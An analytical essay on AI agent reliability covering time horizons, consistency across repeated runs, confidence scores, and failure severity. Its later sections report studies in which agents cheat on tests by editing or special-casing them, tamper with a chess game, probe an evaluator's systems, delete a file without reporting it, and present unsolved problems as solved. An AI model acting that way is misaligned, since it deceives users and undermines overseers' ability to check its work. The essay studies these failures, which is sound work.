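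If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the slope of GPT-5's published curve, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours and its 99% horizon about 6 minutes. With Opus 4.6's slope, the 99% horizon would be 43 seconds, and with Zhao's slope for GPT-5 it would be 26 minutes. Someone who required 99% reliability before leaving such a model alone with a ten-minute job would do so under Zhao's slope but not under the other two.

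The new suite also includes more open-ended work, where models did worse. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on code and mathematics by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of where the edge lies for work that depends on judgment. Such work is hard to check, so METR cannot score it automatically and a user is less likely to notice a failure.

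### How long a task stays at the edge

Take a task of fixed length and wait for models to improve. If horizons double every d months and the slope stays the same, the time for the success rate to rise from p to q is

months = (d/β) × log₂[(q/(1 − q)) / (p/(1 − p))]

The expression in square brackets is the factor by which the odds of success must grow. Going from 50% to 80% means quadrupling the odds, from 1:1 to 4:1. With d = 3.6 and GPT-5's published slope, that takes about two and a half doublings of the time horizon, or 9 months. Reaching 99% takes about eight doublings, or 29 months from the 50% point. The odds quadruple every 9 months, so the success rate goes from 50% to 80%, then to 94% and then to 98.5%. Because the curve is symmetrical, the same task would also have taken 9 months to go from 20% to 50%.

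These times depend on the shape of the curve, as the table shows. All of its rows assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Curve | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 99% horizon | Months from 50% to 80% | Months from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, published horizons | 5.5 | 280 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5, Zhao's slope | 3.5 | 63 | 6 | 22 |
| Ord's half-life | 3.1 | 69 | 6 | 22 |
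| Weibull through GPT-5's published horizons | 5.5 | 570 | 9 | 33 |
| Opus 4.6, METR's horizons | 10 | 2,300 | 12 | 40 |
| Opus 4.6, one slope for all models | 5.2 | 240 | 9 | 28 |

The last row deserves the most weight. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting its data and tested several by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Of those tested, the one that used the same slope for every model gave the best predictions, which suggests that much of the difference between models' slopes is noise. The common slope also gives nearly the same waiting times as GPT-5's published horizons. Nine months is a reasonable central estimate of the wait between 50% and 80% success. The estimate for 99% is much weaker because it relies on the part of the curve that METR considers too uncertain to report.

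The user in the previous section, who paid 20 for a check that caught three failures in four, began delegating when the model succeeded 60% of the time and stopped checking at about 93%. With GPT-5's published slope, the success rate on a task of fixed length would take about 14 months to rise from 60% to 93%. It would take another 9 months to pass 98%, and throughout those months her expected loss would be higher than it was just before she stopped checking.

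Faster progress shortens the wait for any one task to become reliable. When Ord made this kind of estimate in 2025, horizons were doubling every seven months, and the half-life rule implied that the success rate on a task would take about one year to rise from 50% to 80% and about four years to rise from 50% to 99%. But faster progress does not narrow the range of tasks at the edge. If the slope stays the same as GPT-5's, tasks with success rates between 20% and 80% will still cover a thirtyfold range of lengths, though the tasks themselves will be longer. A user who always gives the newest model the longest jobs it can usually manage will therefore stay at the edge, however good the models become.

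Tasks also cross the edge at different speeds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks of a few minutes probably crossed the edge quickly and at about the same time, which the constant pace in the table does not reflect.

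### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds more widely, messiness delays the point at which models can only just do a task, but doesn't necessarily prolong that period.

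Automatic scoring also overstates what agents can do. METR found in later work that agents' performance dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of running tests on it. An agent's code can pass every test and still be unusable, and a user who relies on the same tests will not notice the problem.

A time horizon also depends on whose time it measures. When METR gave people tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to GPT-5's 137-minute horizon, it would correspond to between 8 and 27 minutes of work for somebody who knew the project. An employee who knows the project and expects a job to take her two hours could easily assume it is within GPT-5's horizon when it is far beyond it.

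Workplace evidence also suggests that models reach their limits on shorter tasks than METR's figures imply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal usage data.

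Even on METR's own tasks, the error bars are wide. GPT-5's original 50% horizon had a 95% interval from 68 to 281 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for the same model rose to 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The increase came mostly from the choice of tasks and from chance. Of the 31 tasks in that suite that were eight hours or longer, only 5 had been timed with a person completing them, and the lengths of the rest were estimated.

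METR's analysis of its human times suggests that four in five individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four in five estimates are within a factor of four. These errors flatten the fitted curve because they mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. With this correction, the 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon instead of ten times, close to the ratio for GPT-5, and the wait for success on a task to rise from 50% to 80% falls from 12 months to about 9.

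*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to include the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages their times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

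How long a task stays at the edge depends on the doubling time and the slope. Neither changes if all the human times are too long or too short by the same factor, so the estimate of 9 months is more reliable than any claim about which tasks are at the edge today. One bias that ErnestScribbler could not test might still change the estimate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than the published trend.

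## Why a success rate says little about reliability

Time horizons are calculated from success rates averaged over many tasks, and very different systems can have the same average. Suppose two assistants each get 90% of a bookkeeper's payments right. One is erratic, with a 90% chance of success on every payment. The other is patchy, always succeeding on domestic invoices, which make up 90% of the payments, and always failing on foreign ones.

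A measure called pass^k tells them apart. It is the probability that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For the erratic assistant, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For the patchy one it is 90%, because a task that succeeds once succeeds every time. These are the two extremes. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 is 43% if every task is equally risky, 90% if every task always succeeds or always fails, and somewhere in between for any mixture. (A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rewards a model for getting lucky once.)

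The difference affects how many errors go unnoticed. Out of 1,000 payments, each assistant gets 100 wrong. If the bookkeeper has time to check only 100, and knows that the patchy assistant fails on foreign invoices, she can check those and catch every error. With the erratic assistant, any 100 payments she checks will contain about 10 errors, so about 90 wrong payments will go out. Running each payment twice and comparing the results exposes at least nine in ten of the erratic assistant's errors, because the second run is usually right, but it may expose none of the patchy assistant's, because both runs can go wrong in the same way.

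### What repeated runs show

Real models are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, would be about 33%. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

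So only about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon were individually at the edge of its capability. On the same assumption, if GPT-5 has completed one of these tasks once, it has an 83% chance of completing it again, rather than 50%. But GPT-5 was probably less reliable than it looked on some of the tasks where it succeeded in every run. METR runs each task only six to eight times, and a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a roughly even chance of succeeding every time.

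Two models with nearly equal average success rates can differ in reliability as much as the invented assistants do. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 simulated office tasks 20 times each. In a typical task, a customer asks for a refund or a change to a booking. An attempt succeeds only if every record in the company's database ends up correct, with no unwanted changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.9% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. About four fifths of GPT-6 Astra's successes were on tasks it completed every time, compared with less than a third of Kimi-K3's.

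Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate in the test, at 66.5%. It succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks, hardly more than GPT-6 Astra, so nearly all of its eight-point lead over Astra came from tasks it completed only some of the time. A company that chose Opus 5 over Astra would get more work done, but there would be almost no additional tasks it could safely leave unsupervised. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a demonstration of one good run could badly mislead someone about its reliability.

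Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores were two to three times as high when only one of three runs had to succeed as when all three did.

It is hard to measure how inconsistent a model is. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran several models five times each on the same 50 tasks. Results varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for one model and on 46% for another. But when the second model was run repeatedly on a larger set of 87 tasks that included those 50, its results varied on only 25%.

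### Four dimensions of reliability

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats reliability as success on every repeated run. This leaves out much of what a user needs to know, such as whether the agent can handle a reworded request and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives a broader definition from engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. It defines reliability as how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. It splits these four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

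| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the time and cost vary between runs |
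| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy that survives when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | Share of accuracy that survives changes in data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Wording | Share of accuracy that survives rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher confidence score than a failure |
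| Predictability | Brier score | How small the squared errors of the confidence scores are, which depends on both calibration and discrimination |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did each task five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. Further runs used rephrased instructions, altered data formats, and tools that failed a fifth of the time.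 After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked the record of the run for broken rules.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

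Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The apparent size of the reliability gains depends partly on the scale. Accuracy on the tracker's leaderboard runs from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even the worst agents score high on robustness, so reliability had less room to improve. The gap to a perfect score shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13, or by more than half. The lack of progress on GAIA is stronger evidence that the gains are small, because it compares new models with their direct predecessors.

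Progress also differed between metrics. Most agents coped well when tools failed, but many still lost accuracy when someone rephrased the instructions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

### Whether consistency dips in the middle

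Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the claim about moderate reliability. For each task it is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. (An early version of the paper contained a mistake that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The group corrected it before publication.)

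The formula is lowest at p = 50% by construction. A task that succeeds half the time is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so any sensible measure of variation would be at its worst there. A model will therefore always score as least consistent on the tasks it completes half the time, and this score isn't evidence that those tasks do the most harm.

A success rate averaged over a whole set of tasks reveals much less about consistency. An average of 50% is compatible with an outcome consistency of 0, if every task is a coin toss, and of 1, if the model always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others. On the tracker's leaderboard, consistency dips only slightly around 50% accuracy. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50% accuracy, but the four other agents with accuracy between 44% and 53% scored between 0.67 and 0.73, about the same as agents with 62% to 71%. The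 least accurate agent scored 0.80, and the three with accuracy of 79% or 80% scored between 0.81 and 0.87. A model with METR's pattern of thirds would score between about 0.7 and 0.8, so agents near 50% on these benchmarks seem to be about as consistent as GPT-5 was near its horizon, or slightly less so.

GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps to six or more. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, consistency either rose or fell steadily with difficulty. They note that one might have expected it to be lowest on medium tasks, with agents consistent on easy tasks and reliably failing hard ones. Where consistency rose, they think the likely reason is that the model was failing hard tasks every time.

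This counts against the idea that AI agents in general become erratic at one middling level of difficulty, but much less against a dip in consistency at a middling success rate. If tasks within a level were alike, a strong model whose success rate fell from 90% on easy tasks to 75% on medium ones and 60% on hard ones would become steadily less consistent as it got closer to 50%, while a weak model that went from 40% to 25% to 10% would become steadily more consistent. Both patterns fit the formula. With only three levels, a dip would show up only if a model's success rate passed 50% near the medium level.

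The finding also concerns only how often results vary, which is one way a failure can surprise someone. It is relevant to the chance that a failure goes uncaught in the formula for harm, but does not measure that chance. An agent that always fails the hardest tasks may be less dangerous than one that fails them occasionally, because its user is more likely to learn to do those tasks herself, provided she finds out about the failures.

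### Confidence scores and broken rules

An agent could make up for being erratic by warning its user when it is likely to be wrong. How useful those warnings are depends on two separate properties of its confidence scores, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual success rate, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a bookkeeper choose which of its payments to check.

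Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but the improvement was uneven, and every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Discrimination scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, had the lowest score, 0.54.

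If that pattern holds elsewhere, newer models know better how often they fail without knowing much better when. This matters more as failures become rarer. At a 50% success rate a user who gets no useful warning can reasonably check everything, but at 95% she would have to check twenty results to find one error. (How far confidence scores can support a decision to deploy a model is a question for a later section.)

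These scores come from asking the agent, after it had finished, how confident it was. Other methods, such as a second model that reviews the whole run, might do better. Errors in a benchmark also distort the results. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right will appear overconfident. Calibration on τ-bench improved markedly once the group removed the 24 faulty tasks.

The safety results are more encouraging. In τ-bench's airline tasks, newer models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and each company's most capable model broke them least often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. On the tracker, the least accurate agent broke a rule on about a third of tasks, compared with 1% to 6% for the five most accurate.

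It is less clear that violations also became milder. Among those five agents, harm-severity scores range from 0.45 to 0.88, nearly as widely as for all 15. With so few violations, and a language model judging them, much of this spread could be chance. The tests also hold the stakes fixed, so they show that a better model breaks fewer rules on the same airline bookings, but not whether its users would then trust it with something more valuable.

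### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which its users can guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time. A model may also do well on a benchmark and then do poorly when a request is worded differently. These problems would disappear in a model that never failed, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that reliability still needs separate measurement because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

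A success rate is a weaker guide to reliability when a task has to succeed many times. With an average success rate of 90%, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed (pass^8) can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. At 99% the range shrinks to between 92% and 99%, and at 99.9% it almost vanishes. So for someone who needs a task done a few times, the objection becomes a good one well before models are perfect. It still fails for a thousand attempts, because even with an average of 99.9%, the chance that all of them succeed could be anywhere from 37% to 99.9%. A company that runs the same task all day therefore has reason to care about consistency even at success rates where an occasional user can ignore it.

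The tracker's scores give the objection some support, since more accurate agents are usually more reliable. The six most reliable agents all have accuracy above 65%, and no agent below 50% accuracy scores higher than 0.77 for reliability. But GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average on Li's office tasks and very different records over 20 attempts.

The objection should hold best for very easy questions, because a strong model should already score as high as possible on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

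On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 19%, although it was right 69% of the time on a single try.

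Getting 16 answers right in a row is hard, so a low score on that test does not by itself show that a model is erratic. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each attempt, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because almost all of its errors were on the same few questions. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of the questions and all four times on 97.5%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

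A fixed set of failures is easier to guard against only if people can tell where the failures will happen, and here they mostly could not have. Among the 12 best models, a model that failed anywhere in a family of four questions usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, while the other three caused little trouble. A user who had tried one of those three would have had no reason to expect a problem with the fourth.

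About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. More reasoning did little to correct them. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for whole families rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions.

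People took about a minute to answer a typical question, while the best models have time horizons of many hours on software tasks. By that measure the questions are well within the models' capability, yet the models still get some of them wrong every time. A long time horizon doesn't rule out isolated failures on short tasks, especially in areas such as vision that METR's software tasks hardly test.

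Failures are far more common in this test than in ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The results also don't show that models are less reliable than people. People working without tools answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time on a single try, which is lower than the best models' average over all the questions, and nobody asked them to answer the same question repeatedly. People did best on the visual questions, where the models did worst. The bookkeeper would therefore probably not think to check whether her assistant had misread a figure on a scanned invoice.

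## How models fail on tasks that are nearly too hard for them

A success rate weights all failures equally, but some failures are easier to notice than others and some do more damage. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant receives an invoice that matches no order. It could tell her, and the mismatch would take her a few minutes to deal with. It could pay the invoice against the nearest order. Or it could edit an order until it matched, pay the invoice, and report no problems. She would notice only the first failure. If models near the limit of their ability tend to fail in the other two ways, then both the chance that a failure goes uncaught and the loss it causes (m and L in the formula for harm) are higher near that limit.

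### Plausible answers in place of refusals

Early language models often failed in obvious ways. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) traced how this changed across 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including ten from OpenAI that ranged from a small version of GPT-3 to GPT-4. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and reworking pieces of text.

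The researchers scored difficulty using a feature of each kind of question, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They then asked people how often an average person would fail, and used the replies to put every question on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covered refusals, evasions and text that could not be read as an answer.

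Later models gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones in place of avoidant responses, which had almost vanished by GPT-4. Early avoidance consisted mostly of text that did not answer the question, and little of it was caution, so the failures that disappeared were largely ones that were easy to notice. As questions got harder, the newer models made more errors but mostly did not refuse more often.

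In a second experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They accepted wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty. The main exceptions were easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them. Since the models made more errors on hard questions, the errors that people accepted were concentrated there rather than at middling difficulty. However, most participants were not experts, and they had to judge whatever answers they were given. A real user might give up on a model that kept failing her hardest questions, which would move the peak in accepted errors back towards middling difficulty.

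All of these models are obsolete. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but examples cannot show how common a problem is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) provides better evidence on newer models. It gave language models a graduate economics exam and also asked each model to rate the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models picked out the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success. Such a model could warn users about hopeless tasks, but not about tasks at the edge of its ability, which it sometimes gets right.

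Even when a model notices that something is wrong, it may not tell the user. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found that models sometimes recognise that a problem has no solution and present it as solved anyway. The tests included recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes similar failures in social science. When language models carried out studies without human checkpoints, weak designs and infeasible analyses could go forward as publication-ready work. Adding checkpoints improved reliability most on a historical dataset that few published papers use, and less on well-known health datasets. We would expect this pattern if models produce finished-looking work whether or not they know the material. Even with checkpoints, many of the studies had no convincing way to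 separate cause from correlation.

### Cheating and overstated success

An agent that cannot do a task as asked may still find a way to make it look done. Researchers call this cheating, or reward hacking, because developers train models by rewarding results that pass a check. Neither term necessarily implies that the agent intends to deceive.

A clean way to measure cheating is to set tasks that nobody can complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks with unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions, to stop and point out any faulty test, and to leave the tests alone. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated. Some edited the tests. Others wrote code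 that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison returned true.

In one experiment, a test in each task was altered to make the task impossible. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large, real software projects, but only 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which involve writing a single short function. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that cheating grows with difficulty, for two reasons. The two sets of tasks differed in complexity but not in the chance of honest success, which was zero in both. The agents also had a full set of tools on SWE-bench and almost none on LiveCodeBench.

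The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop also helped. On the contradictory version of SWE-bench, this option reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. So at least some of the cheating happened because the agents had no other way to finish, and a user can give them one.

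Cheating was also harder to detect in complex work. Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor the agents. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks are more complex.

Models can sometimes solve tasks at the edge of their ability honestly, but cheating inflates their apparent success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. About 21% of the attempts that did not end in an honest solution passed through cheating.

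Suppose this share is the same however good a model is. A model that honestly succeeds 20% of the time would then appear to succeed 37% of the time, and nearly half of its passes would be false. At an honest success rate of 50%, it would appear to succeed 60% of the time, and one pass in six would be false. At 90%, one pass in 44 would be false. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) reports that 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This is close to the one in six for a model that honestly succeeds half the time, although the tasks and models were different.

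On these assumptions, false passes are most common when the model is weak, so cheating by itself does not peak at middling success rates. But few people give work to a model that succeeds 20% of the time, while many might give it to one that succeeds 50% of the time. With the harshest of Kouremetis's instructions not to cheat, the agents' cheating rate fell from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before.

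Impossible tasks have also produced some of the most extreme behaviour. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a chess experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat an engine far stronger than itself. The model tampered with the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

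Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it did the work properly is therefore a poor check.

The largest recent comparison of models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat on what the company calls ordinary tasks. In December 2026 it covered 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, recounts. These were some of the results:

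| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between top and bottom is far too wide to be chance. Because the tracker does not vary the difficulty of its tasks, it cannot show whether agents cheat more on tasks near the limit of their ability. It does show that some agents cheat often on tasks that nobody designed to be impossible, and that the choice of model can change the cheating rate by a factor of nearly 80. On this evidence, how a developer trains a model probably matters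 more than how close a task is to the model's limit.

### Failures that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' failure is erratic and how much is systematic by splitting a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 when a model always fails in the same way.

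On a set of tasks that a model simply passes or fails, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if someone ran it again. If a model passes a task with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Dividing the variance by the error gives p. Error-incoherence is 90% for the erratic assistant in the previous section and zero for the patchy one. Near GPT-5's time horizon, only about a third of tasks had mixed results. If GPT-5 had even odds on those, its error-incoherence across all the tasks near its horizon would be about one in six. A second attempt may therefore repeat most failures near a model's horizon.

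Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, running each model at least 30 times on most questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. Variance accounted for a much larger share of the errors in the long runs, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

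Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. If that trend holds for other models, scaling up will remove many systematic failures on hard tasks, and a higher proportion of the remaining failures will be erratic.

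When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. The bookkeeper could likewise have her assistant match the invoices several times and compare the results before it pays them. Once it has sent the money, another run doesn't help. Most people also run a task only once, so they can't tell whether another run would have come out differently.

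The tests in the paper all had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate if training had rewarded the wrong thing. Cheating looks like such a case. If a model cheats on 76% of impossible tasks, then when someone repeats a task on which it cheated, it will on average cheat again at least 76% of the time, so comparing two runs would rarely expose the cheating.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found accuracy close to the maximum, but models from different developers made identical errors on the hardest questions, so checking one model's answers against another's would have confirmed those errors. Many of them involved updating a probability given new evidence, or areas where the science is still changing.

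Long instructions can cause another kind of failure. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), models copied out a text while applying a list of word replacements. As the load grew, they lost their place in the text, made the wrong replacements, and changed words that no rule covered. Anyone who checked only the requested changes would miss the third kind of error. Similarly, if an agent corrected the ten entries the bookkeeper had flagged and altered an eleventh, the extra change would probably go unnoticed.

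### How bad the failures are

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains one of the few published breakdowns of failures by severity. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied work tasks, and other professionals compared models' results with those of a human expert without knowing which was which. The 220 tasks compared this way took the expert almost seven hours each, on average. GPT-5 beat the expert 39% of the time, so this work was at the edge of its capability.

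Other experts then graded the GPT-5 results that had lost to an expert's work. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They judged about 26% to be bad but not dangerous, and about 23% to be better than the expert's work. The remaining half or so were usable but weaker than the expert's.

At most 61% of GPT-5's results lost, so fewer than 2% of all its results were catastrophic. But if each catastrophic result did 100 times as much harm as a bad one, catastrophic results would account for over 90% of the combined harm from bad and catastrophic results.

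In GDPval, an expert's work cost $361 per task on average, a review of the model's work cost $86, and the model itself cost less than a dollar. Delegating without review saves about $360 a task. With a catastrophic result in 1.8% of tasks, that saving disappears once the average catastrophe costs about $20,000, even if all other failures cost nothing. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more. If the model's work is reviewed and an expert redoes it whenever the model's version is not better, the saving falls to about $55 a task.

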